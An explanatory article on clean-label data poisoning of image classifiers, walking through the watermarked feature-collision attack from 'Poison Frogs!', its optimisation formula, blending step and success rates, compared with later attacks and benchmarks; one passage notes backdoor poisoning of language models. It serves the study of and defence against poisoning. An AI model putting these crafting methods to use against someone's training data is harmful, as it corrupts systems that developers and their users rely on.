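# Watermarked poisons in end-to-end training: how they work, how visible they are and how they are detected

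## Clean-label poisoning and the ways a network is trained

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through its training data. The attacker adds or alters some of the examples so that the finished system makes errors that suit the attacker. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a form of data poisoning against image classifiers that uses only correctly labelled pictures. When training can change the whole network, the attack relies on a faint overlay, or watermark, of the picture that the attacker wants misclassified. The overlay is an addition to a simpler attack.

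### Networks, features and boundaries

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Researchers in this field run many of their tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small photographs in ten classes, including airplane, bird, dog and frog. Its training set holds 50,000 pictures, each labeled with its class. Researchers keep a separate test set out of training and use it to measure how often the trained classifier is right.

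The classifiers are neural networks, which consist of stacked layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer below using adjustable numbers called weights. Training goes through the training set many times (one pass is an epoch) and adjusts the weights a little at each step to bring the network's outputs closer to the labels.

The last layer receives a list of numbers from the layer before it rather than the picture's pixels. These numbers can serve as the picture's coordinates in a space with one dimension per number, called the feature space. InceptionV3, a large and widely used network, gives each picture 2,048 coordinates, while the small network that Shafahi and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 gives it a little over 190. In a well-trained network, pictures of frogs lie near each other in this space, as do pictures of airplanes. The last layer then only has to place a flat decision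 boundary between the groups, and the side a picture falls on determines its class.

Suppose an attacker wants the classifier to label one particular photograph of an airplane, the target, as a frog. The attacker alters some ordinary pictures of frogs, called base images. An altered picture that ends up in the training set is called a poison. The attacker does not alter the target, and it never enters the training set.

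### Three aims of poisoning

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies poisoning attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goal. Availability attacks make the whole system worse. In 2008, for example, researchers filled spam emails with words typical of legitimate mail, so that a spam filter trained on them began to throw out good messages. Such damage is fairly easy to notice because it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary tests.

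Targeted poisoning changes a network's output on a few chosen inputs but not on others. For example, a particular image of an airplane might be classified as a frog. A developer who checks only overall accuracy would see nothing wrong.

Backdoor poisoning uses a trigger, a pattern that the attacker puts into the poisons and later adds to an input at test time. The network then assigns the attacker's label to any input that carries the trigger. The early BadNets attack of 2017 used a small patch as the trigger, while other researchers blended the trigger into the whole image. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test data.

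Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) call attacks of the airplane kind "triggerless" in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, a benchmark that put several attacks through the same tests. They add that the field contrasts one target with many only by convention, since a triggerless attack could also aim at a collection of pictures. The main difference is whether the attack needs a trigger in the input, which matters because attackers often cannot alter the input. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email but cannot edit the competitor's messages. Face recognition at a staffed security desk poses the same problem. Evasion attacks are also ruled out in these cases, because they leave training alone and slightly alter the input to a finished classifier.

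### Clean labels and scraped data

An attacker who controlled the labels could add the airplane photograph itself to the training set with the label "frog" and let the network memorise it, without altering any frog images. According to NIST, this is why researchers mostly assume that the attacker does not control the labels when they study targeted poisoning.

In a clean-label attack, the poisons keep the label that a human would give them, so an altered image of a frog still looks like a frog and is still labelled "frog". *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), describes this as an attack that modifies the input and preserves the label. It suits situations in which someone other than the attacker does the labelling. Human reviewers, for example, may label each picture in a collection as it looks to them. In malware detection, anyone can submit a file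 to a shared threat database, and antivirus engines then assign the label.

Shafahi and colleagues proposed that an attacker could leave the altered frogs on a website and wait for a program that collects training pictures to pick them up, but they did not test this step. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found an inexpensive method. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. Some of the listed domains have since expired, and anyone can buy them and serve different pictures from the same addresses. By their estimate, an attacker could have spent 60 dollars to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. The buyer of a domain chooses the picture but cannot change the caption, which is stored in the published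 list. This is close to what a clean-label attack assumes, namely that the attacker controls the picture but not its label.

In the same work, Carlini and colleagues say they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. They also point out that poisons don't have to be stealthy in a dataset that nobody curates. Making a poison look like an ordinary frog is therefore useful mainly where a person, or some independent process, checks the pictures or assigns the labels.

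Schwarzschild and colleagues doubt that one attacker could supply many pictures to a dataset compiled from image searches. They searched Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted where the first 100 results for each came from. The largest source for each class supplied between 5 pictures (frogs) and 14 (dogs). They calculate that even an attacker who supplied a tenth of one class in a 1,000-class dataset would control only 0.01% of the whole.

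Even a small share of poisoned data can be harmful, though. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents compromised language models of very different sizes, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. These experiments tested backdoors in text, so they are weak evidence about how many poisoned images an attacker needs, but they suggest that the percentage of poisoned data can be a poor measure of danger.

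### Frozen, warm and from scratch

How much a poison can do depends heavily on which weights training is allowed to change, and on where those weights start.

In transfer learning, developers take a network already trained on a large dataset, freeze all of its layers except the last, and train a new last layer for their own task. They do this when they have little data of their own. The frozen layers serve as a fixed feature extractor, so they assign a picture the same coordinates before and after training.

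In end-to-end training every layer can change, so a picture's coordinates in feature space can change too. The term "end-to-end" covers two different procedures. Training from scratch begins with random weights, and the poisons are in the training set from the first epoch. A warm start begins with weights trained on clean data and continues training on data that include the poisons.

The 2018 experiments with watermarks used a warm start. Shafahi and colleagues first trained their small network on clean CIFAR-10 pictures for 200 epochs, until it correctly classified every training picture and 74.5% of the test pictures. They then added the poisons and trained all layers for 10 more epochs at a very low learning rate, so each step changed the weights only slightly. They kept these runs short because they had to retrain the whole network hundreds of times to measure a success rate.

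Schwarzschild and colleagues object that this is "not really transfer learning in the usual sense", because the second round of training reuses the first round's data with poisons inserted. In effect, this setup assumes that the attacker can tamper with the training set only during the last few epochs.

When Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt the warm-start experiment, the attack succeeded in 92% of trials with 50 poisons. In their benchmark for training from scratch, it succeeded in about 1% of trials with 500 poisons. The two tests also differed in network, training routine and how far the poisons could depart from their base images, so the starting weights do not account for the whole gap. Still, a success rate "in end-to-end training" is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two procedures was used.

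### What the attacker knows

Shafahi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, but nothing about the training data. They thought this reasonable because many developers start from the same few public networks. Anyone can download a standard ResNet or Inception trained on ImageNet, a large public photo collection, and study the same weights that a developer will freeze.

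NIST classes this combination as a "gray-box" attack, in which the attacker has partial knowledge. Schwarzschild and colleagues call a test "white-box" when the attacker has the same feature extractor as the victim, so the two labels can describe much the same attacker.

The assumption fits transfer learning best, since the frozen layers that the attacker studied stay the same in the finished classifier. With a warm start, the attacker knows the initial weights but not the final ones. With training from scratch, no trained weights exist yet when the attacker makes the poisons, so the attacker has to work on a stand-in network and hope that the poisons carry over.

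### Feature collision

The attacker's task is to make a picture that looks like a frog to a person and has the coordinates of the airplane in feature space. Shafahi and colleagues turn this into a minimisation. Among all possible pictures x, find the one that makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target, b is the base image, and f(x) is the list of feature coordinates the network computes for an image x. The double bars with the small 2 mean the squared distance between two lists, which is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers.

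The first term measures how far the candidate lies from the airplane in feature space, and is zero when their features match. The second term measures how far the candidate's pixels have moved from the original frog, and the number β sets how much this term counts. A larger β keeps the picture closer to the frog but may leave its features farther from the airplane's.

To find such a picture, the procedure starts from the unaltered frog and alternates between two steps:

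- The forward step works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the distance to the airplane in feature space, and moves all pixels a little way in the direction that shortens it.
- The backward step pulls the result part of the way back towards the original frog, by taking a weighted average of the two pictures. The larger β is, the more weight the frog gets.

Shafahi and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 rounds of this on InceptionV3 and set 12,000 for an attack on their small network. The method works because f is so complex and nonlinear that small changes to many pixels can together move an image far in feature space. Evasion attacks exploit the same property.

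A network trained on clean data would classify the resulting poison as an airplane because its features lie among those of airplanes, but the training set labels it "frog". If only the last layer can change, training can fit that label only by moving the decision boundary until the poison falls on the frog side. The target's features are very close to the poison's, so the target is likely to end up on the frog side too. Training does not correct this, because the target is not in the training set.

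### One poison against a frozen network

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on the task of telling dogs from fish. They froze every layer of InceptionV3 except the last, which started from random weights, and trained that layer on 900 pictures of each class plus a single poison. They had first removed from the test set any picture that also appeared in the training set, because the attack becomes trivial if the target and the base can be the same image. Each of the remaining 1,099 test pictures served as the target once, with its own poison and training run.

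All 1,099 attacks succeeded, and the network's median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6%. Accuracy on the test pictures fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and by 0.4 points in the worst case, so the attack would have been hard to notice from the usual performance figures. An earlier method by Koh and Liang, which estimates how strongly each training example influences a given prediction, had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. Shafahi and colleagues found that the poison rotated the last layer's boundary by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first epoch. This fits the explanation that the boundary rotates to include the poison. The success rate stayed at 100% when they replaced the second term of the sum with a hard limit of 2 out of 255 on the change to any pixel value.

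Shafahi and colleagues caution that the 100% success rate they achieved is not generally attainable in transfer learning. Their network was certain to overfit, that is, to memorise its whole training set, including the poison, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights per class and the training set had only 1,801 pictures. Each picture imposes one condition on the weights, so with more weights than conditions and no duplicate pictures, some setting of the weights satisfies every condition. Adding classes does not remove the attack's advantage, because each new class brings another 2,048 weights. When they added 900 cats to the dogs and fish, the attack again succeeded on all 100 targets they tried.

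Memorising the poison is not enough for the attack to work, however. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran a stricter test of transfer learning, using a network whose frozen layers had trained on a different collection of images. They trained its new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, 25 of them poisons, and no pixel value in a poison could differ from its base by more than 8 out of 255. With the same amount of data, this kind of classifier could memorise almost all its training pictures, fitting 99.98% of them. Feature collision still succeeded in only 22% of trials. The network gives the target the poison's label only if the two lie close together in feature space, which was probably harder to arrange here. CIFAR-10 pictures have far fewer pixels to adjust than ImageNet photographs, and the training routine cropped and flipped pictures at random, which shifts a poison's features away from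 where the attacker placed them.

Frozen layers keep the target image's position in feature space fixed, so the attacker can design a poison to match it. When Shafahi and colleagues let every layer of their small CIFAR-10 network change during training, a single poisoned frog image placed at the target airplane's position in feature space no longer worked.

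## Why one poison fails and what blending in the target changes

The network in the failed attack was a scaled-down AlexNet, an early design for image classifiers, with two layers of small filters that scan the picture followed by three ordinary layers. Shafahi and colleagues made the poisoned frog by feature collision with the target airplane, setting β to 0.1, and retrained every layer from the warm start.

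Plots of the network's feature space before and after retraining show what the poison did. The space has far more than two dimensions, so the points are projected onto a plane. One axis runs from the centre of the airplanes to the centre of the frogs. The other is chosen so that the plane also contains the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary, which makes it possible to see which side each picture lies on.

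Before retraining, the poison and the target overlapped, so the collision had worked. After retraining, the poison was back among the frogs, the target was still among the airplanes, and the network classified both correctly. A flat projection can shrink the distance between points but not increase it, so the gap that opened between the poison and the target is real.

### How far the boundary turned

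In the frozen InceptionV3 network, the poison had turned the boundary by about 23 degrees. Shafahi and colleagues measured the small network the same way, by comparing its last-layer weights after training on clean data and after training on poisoned data. Its boundary turned by a fraction of a degree.

The boundary stayed almost still, so the poison must have moved from the airplane side to the frog side. A picture's coordinates can change only if weights below the last layer change, so training must have changed those weights. The angles for end-to-end training come from runs with 50 poisons, not from the single-poison run, but one poison is unlikely to have turned the boundary further than 50 did.

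The angles show that the two networks fitted their poisons differently, but they don't measure how much of the difference between 23 degrees and almost none comes from freeing the lower layers, because the experiments differed in other ways too. InceptionV3's last layer started from random weights and trained for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. The small network's last layer already fitted the data and trained at a learning rate more than 500 times lower, so its boundary would probably have turned less even with the layers below it frozen.

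### Why crafting and training work against each other

Shafahi and colleagues explain the failure of the single poison with an argument in four steps:

1. Feature collision exploits flaws in the network's early layers, where the filters respond to slight pixel changes that mean nothing to a person.
2. The poison's label is correct, so a network that places the poison among the airplanes makes an error on its training data.
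3. When every layer can change, training can remove this error by repairing the filters, so that the slight pixel changes no longer have the same effect.
4. After the repair, the poison is an ordinary frog in feature space. It no longer has any connection to the target, which stays where it was.

They conclude that crafting poisons and training the network have opposed objectives. A single poison may therefore fail even when the target is an airplane that lies far from the rest of its class.

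Shafahi and colleagues compare training on a lone poison to adversarial training, a defence against evasion attacks. In adversarial training, developers generate slightly altered pictures that fool the network, then train on them with the correct labels. A lone poison is also a picture of this kind, so slipping it into the training set gives the network a little adversarial training against the attacker's own method.

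Their evidence is weaker on where the repair happens. The plots cover only the last feature layer, so they show that something below the boundary changed but not how far down. A later attack, *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020), gives some reason to doubt that the early layers must change. It optimised its poisons by simulating a few steps of the victim's training. Layer-by-layer plots of a compromised network show its 50 poisons lying with the target's class in the early layers and moving to their own class only in the last feature layer. A network can therefore fit a poison's label while its early layers still group the poison with the wrong class. This does not refute the explanation of the 2018 failure, since MetaPoison designs its poisons to survive training, but it makes the claim that the early layers change look like a guess.

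Huang and colleagues also found that a single altered dog image could occasionally poison ResNet20, a deeper network, even when they trained it from scratch. The poison that failed in 2018 was much more weakly linked to its target, because the two matched only in one layer and only under one set of weights.

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2019) gives a condition under which a collision succeeds. Once the network has learned the poison's label, it gives the target the same label if the target is closer to the poison than the poison is to the decision boundary. In end-to-end training the distance between poison and target can grow, and in the single-poison run it grew until the boundary lay between the two images. The attacker therefore needs a way to keep them close during retraining.

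### Blending the target into the base image

Shafahi and colleagues looked for this in the pixels. Before they craft a poison, they replace the base image with a weighted average of itself and the target:

b ← γ·t + (1−γ)·b

Here b is the base image, t is the target and γ is the opacity, the share of the target in the blend. The calculation applies separately to every pixel value.

At an opacity of 0.3, a pixel with the value 200 in the frog picture and 80 in the airplane picture becomes 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 200 = 164. It changes by 36, which is 30% of the difference between the two pictures at that point. If the next pixel is also 200 in the frog picture but 180 in the airplane picture, it becomes 0.3 × 180 + 0.7 × 200 = 194. A patch of the frog picture that was even now contains a step of 30, a faint copy of the step of 100 in the airplane picture. All of the airplane's edges and shading appear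 in the frog picture this way, at 30% of their contrast, and the frog's own edges keep 70% of theirs.

Blending also brings the whole image closer to the target. The difference between the blended image and the target is (1−γ)(b − t), so an opacity of 0.3 reduces the pixel distance between them to 70% of its original value.

The blending comes first and the feature collision second. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, set out this order when they rebuilt the attack to test a defence against it. If w stands for the blended image, the attacker now searches for the picture x that minimises

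‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − w‖²

The search starts from the blended image, and the second term keeps the result close to that image instead of the clean frog, so the backward step preserves the overlay. If the attacker blended after crafting the collision, many pixels would change by tens of values, which would probably move the poison away from the coordinates it had reached.

A finished poison thus matches the target's features under the old weights and also contains some of the target's content. The attack needs both. When Shafahi and colleagues left out either the overlay or the collision step in an ablation, it failed. Researchers had already blended backdoor triggers into images in 2017, but a watermark needs no separate trigger, because the target itself contains the whole pattern.

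### Why the overlay is harder to train away

The difference between an overlay and an adversarial perturbation is easiest to see in the first layer of the network. Each filter multiplies the pixel values in a small patch by its weights, then sums the results and adds a constant. Its output on a blended patch is therefore the same blend of its outputs on the two original patches. If a filter gives 10 on a patch of the airplane and 2 on the matching patch of the frog, it gives 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 on a blend of 30% airplane and 70% frog.

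This holds for any filter weights. Retraining can change the 10 and the 2, but the blended patch will still give 30% of the first plus 70% of the second. An adversarial perturbation has no such guarantee, because the attacker chose it for its large effect on one particular set of weights, and a small change in those weights can cancel that effect.

The guarantee ends after the first layer, where the network sets negative results to zero and the exact proportions are lost. Later layers could in principle learn to ignore the faint airplane, so the overlay makes it more likely, but not certain, that the poison keeps something in common with the target at every depth.

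Zhu and colleagues found a related effect when they tried to make feature collisions work on several networks at once. To attack a picture of a fish, they altered pictures of hooks, and parts of the fish began to appear in them, its tail in one and almost the whole animal in another. They attribute this to the number of constraints, because the poison has to match hundreds or thousands of coordinates in each network and the optimisation often satisfies them by drawing the target into the picture. When the flaws of one network are not enough for a poison to work, it tends to acquire the target's real content, which watermarking adds from the start.

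Blending the target into the poisons helps only if training on them also changes how the network represents the target. Retraining can reduce the error on a frog with a faint airplane over it in two ways. It can give more weight to the frog's features, which doesn't affect the target. Or it can stop treating this airplane's pattern as evidence for the class "airplane", which strongly affects the target because the target contains the same pattern at full strength. The attack works only if retraining does enough of the second.

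*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives a more exact way to think about this. Training changes the weights in small steps, and the gradient of the error determines the direction of each step. If an attacker could insert the airplane with the label "frog", the resulting steps would push the network towards classifying it as a frog. A clean-label attacker cannot insert this mislabelled image, but can make poisons whose gradients point in roughly the same direction. Each step that improves the fit to such poisons then also moves the target towards the wrong class. The paper uses this idea to build a new attack and does not analyse the watermark, but the idea helps to explain why a single poison fails and how the overlay changes the result.

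In the last layer, the gradient for a picture depends only on its features and the error in the network's output. A poison labelled "frog" that has exactly the target's features therefore produces the same gradient there as the mislabelled airplane would. When all other layers are frozen, training uses only this gradient, so a perfect collision has the same effect as a false label.

In end-to-end training, the lower layers also have gradients, which depend on the input those layers receive. An unblended poison is almost entirely frog at that level, so its gradients can point in a quite different direction from those of a mislabelled airplane. With the overlay, the airplane supplies 30% of the pixel values that enter the first layer's gradient. This should bring the two gradients closer together, although nobody in the work discussed here measured by how much.

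The same reasoning has to explain why the attack moves one airplane and leaves the others in place. *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a general tendency that may be part of the answer. After a training step on one picture, a neural network's predictions change a lot for similar pictures and little for dissimilar ones. For example, a step on an Egyptian cat changes the prediction for a Persian cat, while a step on a German shepherd hardly changes the prediction for a trailer truck. In a linear classifier, by contrast, a step on one picture can have a large effect on the prediction for a dissimilar one. According to *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (2021), the tendency appears very early in training, long before accuracy levels off.

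If this extends to blended pictures, a training step on a frog picture that contains a faint copy of one airplane should change the model's prediction for that airplane more than for most others. This remains a conjecture, because the similarity in the cat example is between kinds of object, and a frog picture with a 30% overlay still shows mostly a frog.

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, puts the role of similarity into a formula. It comes from kernel regression, a method that predicts a new point from its similarity to the training points and that serves as a mathematical model of very wide networks. Suppose that m poisons with the label y sit close together at a point p. Their effect on the prediction for a test point t is then

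k(t, p) · y · m / (c + k(p, p) · m)

where k measures the similarity of two points and c is a constant that reflects how strongly the method resists fitting individual examples. More poisons increase the effect, but with diminishing returns. The factor k(t, p) multiplies everything else, so poisons that have no similarity to the target have no effect, however many there are.

One of the similarity measures that Granziol considers falls off exponentially with the squared distance between two points, which allows a rough estimate of the effect of blending. Blending the airplane into the frog at an opacity of 0.3 cuts the pixel distance between them to 70% of its original value, and therefore the squared distance to 49%. If the clean frog had a similarity of 0.1 to the airplane, the blended frog would have a similarity of about 0.32, and each poison would have roughly three times the effect.

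The analogy has limits. Granziol's poisons are mislabelled and carry a trigger, and they form a tight cluster, unlike poisons made from 50 different frogs. More seriously, the measure of similarity in this model stays fixed during training, so the model behaves like a network with frozen features, in which no repair can take place. It helps explain why closeness to the target matters, but not why the overlay's effect lasts when the features change.

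Shafahi and colleagues' plot of a successful attack is the most direct evidence on that point. The attack used 50 poisons made from 50 randomly chosen frogs, each with the target airplane blended in at 30%. The overlay shifted the base images towards the target in feature space even before the collision step. During retraining the poisons moved into the frog region, as the single poison had, but this time the target moved there with them. The network misclassified the airplane because of this move, since the boundary still turned by no more than a fraction of a degree.

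### Whether the overlap is inseparable

Shafahi and colleagues write that the watermark allows "some inseparable feature overlap" between poison and target, but "inseparable" is too strong if taken literally. A frog image with the airplane blended in at 30% opacity still lies 70% of the original distance from the airplane in pixel space. Geiping and colleagues point out that deep networks can fit arbitrary training data. A network could therefore give different labels to two pictures this far apart if both were in its training set.

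However, the target is not in the training set, so only the other airplanes, through the features they share with it, help keep it classified as an airplane. A network that is able to separate the target from the poisons may still not do so, depending on how well it generalises from the other airplanes and how much the poisons disturb the features it uses to recognise airplanes.

Zhu and colleagues found signs that stronger networks do separate the poisons from the target. Their attack places several poisons around the target in feature space instead of placing each one on top of it. They made five poisoned ships for each target frog, added them to a set of 500 pictures, and retrained networks from a warm start. When they arranged the poisons in the last feature layer only, almost every attack failed. Every attack on ResNet50 failed, even though they had used networks of that design to make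 the poisons. The attack succeeded most often on ResNet18, a smaller design they had not used to make the poisons. They suggest that a network that generalises well can learn to tell the poisons from the target and still classify the target correctly.

They then arranged the poisons around the target in several layers, and success rates rose above 60% on every network design used to craft them. This supports the idea behind the watermark, since a match at several depths survived retraining where a match in one layer did not. But these poisons had no overlay, and the networks differed in design as well as size, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how much capacity a network needs to resist a watermark. Testing larger networks would be a natural next step, but Schwarzschild and colleagues found that poisoning results are highly sensitive to changes in the test setup.

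Huang and colleagues also refer to capacity in *MetaPoison*. They trained a network from scratch for 200 epochs with 50 of their poisons and tracked its features. As the network learned to separate the two classes, the target drifted steadily out of its own class and into the poisons' class. They suggest that the poisons had taken on so many of the target's features that the network "no longer has the capacity" to keep them apart. The plots show the drift, but they do not show that capacity was the cause. The target could drift in the same way in a network with plenty of capacity, because nothing in the training data requires it to stay where it was.

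Their results also show that the poison and the target do not have to coincide in the last feature layer. In a warm-start test modelled on the 2018 experiment, MetaPoison succeeded without an overlay, whereas feature collision without one failed. Before retraining, the successful poisons were neither on top of the target in feature space nor among the images of the target's class, yet the target still crossed the boundary. Overlapping features are therefore one way to make the target move with the poisons, and the watermark is a fairly crude way to create that overlap.

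The length of training could also matter. In the short 2018 runs, most of the change in the weights happened in the first epoch. The training error stayed constant over the last few epochs because the network had already learned the poisons' correct labels. More epochs at the same low learning rate might therefore have changed little, but the experiment does not show whether longer or more vigorous training would eventually have moved the target back among the airplanes.

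Later experiments with other attacks give no sign that longer training alone undoes the damage. Huang and colleagues trained 72 copies of ResNet20 at each of three levels of poisoning, with the same bird as the target. The networks fitted their training data after about 50 epochs, but training continued to epoch 200. When poisons made up 5% of the data, the networks misclassified the bird as a dog, and the extra training did not reverse this. At 0.5%, the outcome stayed close to even between bird and dog. Granziol extended the training of a much deeper network from 90 to 450 epochs, with a defence that penalises sensitivity to small changes in the input. Both accuracy on the training data and the success of the poisons rose.

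Neither experiment used a watermark. MetaPoison's poisons are optimised to work at many stages of training, and Granziol's are mislabelled, so no correct label counteracts their effect. A blended frog has neither advantage. Its effect would probably last as long as the network keeps using the airplane's pattern to recognise the poisons, but the studies of longer training do not test this.

The attack's success also depends on the target picture. For *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 100 clean networks on CIFAR-10 and recorded how often each test picture was labelled correctly throughout training. They then used the gradient method of Geiping and colleagues to attack networks trained from scratch, with poisons making up 1% of the data. The attack succeeded in about 94% of trials against pictures that the clean networks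 had often got wrong, but in only about 47% for some classes when the clean networks had classified the pictures correctly and consistently. Xu and colleagues reason that a picture whose label keeps changing during clean training already lies near a boundary, so a small push is enough to move it across. A typical airplane has many similar airplanes that help keep its label stable, so the same faint overlay would be less likely to change it.

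Shafahi and colleagues argue that a moderately sized network like theirs cannot find features that distinguish the target from all of the poisons at once if the poisons come from sufficiently varied base images. This claim is narrower than the word "inseparable" suggests. The network can learn a single blended frog as an exception, by its outline or colouring. Fifty different frogs have much less in common, apart from being frogs and containing the same faint airplane.

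## How many poisons are needed and from how many base images

Each additional poison is another image that the network must separate from the target while still classifying the target as an airplane. If Shafahi and colleagues are right that a moderately sized network can't do this for many different frogs at once, the attack should work better with more poisons and with more varied base images.

### Why the base images should differ

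Variety among the base images could matter because of how each poison changes the network's weights during training. Suppose an attacker makes 50 poisons by blending the same airplane into images of 50 different frogs. Part of the change each poison causes comes from the airplane and is much the same for every poison, while another part comes from the frog's outline and colouring and differs from one poison to the next.

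The 50 similar pushes from the airplane add up to about 50 times one of them. If the frog-specific pushes are unrelated, they partly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of their number, to about seven times one of them. The airplane's effect relative to that of the frog-specific features is then about seven times what it is in a single poison. If all 50 poisons are made from one frog picture, both effects grow 50 times, so the airplane's relative effect stays the same. Real frog pictures resemble each other, so the factor of seven is only an illustration.

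Shafahi and colleagues explain the failure of a single base differently. In their view, training on many altered versions of one correctly labelled picture amounts to adversarial training, which makes the network more robust to the attacker's changes. The search for each poison also starts from the same blended image, so 50 poisons made from one frog may be nearly identical.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this with an ablation, removing one component of the attack at a time. Their target was one airplane image, which the clean network classified as an airplane with roughly 70% probability. The complete attack used the overlay and the collision step on 50 poisons made from random frog images. It succeeded, and most of the effect appeared in the first epoch of retraining. The attack failed when they made all the poisons from one frog image, when they skipped the collision step, and when they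 left out the overlay.

"Poison Frogs!" concludes that the attack requires all three components, but testing one target isn't enough to show this. The complete attack fails on nearly half of randomly chosen airplanes. If a version without one component worked on 30% of targets, it would still fail on a randomly chosen target 70% of the time, so a single failure can't show whether the component is necessary or just helpful. The ablation also compares only one base image with 50, so it doesn't show whether ten frogs used five times each would be enough.

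### Success by number of poisons

Shafahi and colleagues varied the number of poisons between 1 and 70 in steps of five. For each number, they ran 30 attacks from a warm start, with targets and base images drawn at random from the test images of the chosen classes. They used an opacity of 30% or 20% and repeated the series with a second pair of classes. An attack counted as a success only if the network assigned the target to the base images' class, so an attack meant to get a bird classified as a dog failed if the bird was classified as a cat.

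The attack's success rate rose with the number of poisons, reaching about 60% at 50 poisons when the targets were birds and the bases were dogs. It was lower at the lower watermark opacity.

Thirty attacks give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The uncertainty is usually measured by the standard error, √(p(1−p)/N), where p is the observed success rate and N is the number of trials. For 60% over 30 trials, this is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 30) ≈ 0.089, or about 9 percentage points. A 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 42% to 78%. The abstract of the 2018 paper says that about 50 poisons make the attack "reliable", which is a generous description of a success rate in that range.

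The same uncertainty limits what we can infer from the shape of the curve. Shafahi and colleagues say that success rose monotonically (without ever falling). A rise from near zero to 60% over 50 poisons is an average gain of about 6 percentage points per step, which is less than the standard error of a single measurement. With fresh random trials at every step, chance would probably have produced a few dips. They may have reused the same targets from step to step, or they may have meant only the general trend. Either way, we can't use the curve to locate a threshold between, say, 40 and 50 poisons.

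The standard error also covers only random variation in the choice of targets and bases. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that the 2018 trials all started from the same trained network, so the trials don't measure how much the result depends on that network. When they rebuilt the experiment with ten trained networks and random pairs of classes, the attack succeeded in 92% of trials, again with 50 poisons. The difference from the 2018 result is too large to be sampling error. They also retrained for 20 epochs instead of 10, at a similar learning rate, so the number of poisons needed may also depend on the length of retraining.

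Fifty poisons make up 0.1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, or 1% of its frog pictures. With training batches of 128 pictures, about one batch in eight contains a poison. Shafahi and colleagues contrast this with an earlier targeted attack in which poisons had to fill at least 12.5% of every batch, which would be 16 pictures out of 128.

### Choosing an easier target

An attacker who can choose the target may need fewer poisons. Shafahi and colleagues picked the 50 airplanes that the clean network classified correctly but with the least confidence, and attacked each with 50 poisoned frogs at 30% opacity. The attack succeeded on 70% of them, compared with 53% of randomly chosen airplanes.

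They give two reasons why such outliers should be easier to attack. An outlier lies far from most training pictures, so the network can change its output there without losing much accuracy elsewhere. A picture near the decision boundary has to move only slightly to cross it. Both reasons are plausible, but the measured difference is weak evidence for them. If the 53% comes from 30 trials, like the points on the curve, the 17-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points.

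Later experiments with other attacks give much better evidence that the target matters. Huang and colleagues used MetaPoison, which needs no overlay, to attack 20 airplane images with poisoned frog images, and retrained the victim network several times for each target. The success rate varied widely between targets, and they concluded that success depends more on the specific target image than on the pair of classes.

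Xu and colleagues tested the gradient method of Geiping and colleagues on a larger scale. They tried to move each of 100 airplane images into all nine other classes, for a total of 900 combinations. The average success rate was about 79%, but few combinations were near that average. The attack always succeeded for 59% of the 900 combinations, and it succeeded less than 40% of the time for 17%.

If watermarked poisons behave similarly, some birds may need only ten poisons to be classified as dogs, while others may resist 70. A 60% success rate with 50 poisons would then mainly show that 50 are enough for about 60% of the birds, not that each bird has a 60% chance of being misclassified. Xu and colleagues propose a lower bound on the number of poisons for each combination of target and class, which is more useful than an average to someone who wants to protect a particular picture. An attacker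 who can't choose the target, like the retailer who wants to block a competitor's email, has to use as many poisons as that target requires.

### Count or share

Studies of poisoning usually state the attacker's budget as a share of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this measure by keeping the share at 1% while enlarging the training set from 500 images to 50,000, so the number of poisons grew from 5 to 500. If only the share mattered, the success rate should have stayed the same.

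When poisons made up 1% of the training set, the success rate of feature collision with the overlay and a warm start rose unevenly from 46% with 5 poisons to 78% with 500. It dipped three times, from 67% to 63%, from 76% to 72% and from 80% to 78%, but each of these figures has a standard error of about 6 or 7 points. The success rate of the attack of Zhu and colleagues, which surrounds the target with poisons in feature space, fell from 100% to 26%. Which attack looks stronger at 1% therefore depends on the size of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that a percentage alone doesn't allow a fair comparison between attacks.

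It doesn't follow that the count is the right measure. Schwarzschild and colleagues also ran feature collision in their transfer-learning benchmark, where all layers but the last are frozen. There they raised the number of poisons while keeping the training set at 2,500 pictures, and in a separate series they kept the share at 1%. The two series can be compared at equal counts, and the warm-start results allow a similar comparison:

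| Training | Poisons | Training pictures | Share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen layers | 50 | 2,500 | 2% | 23% |
| Frozen layers | 50 | 5,000 | 1% | 10% |
| Frozen layers | 100 | 2,500 | 4% | 59% |
| Frozen layers | 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 23% |
| Frozen layers | 250 | 2,500 | 10% | 93% |
| Frozen layers | 250 | 25,000 | 1% | 14% |
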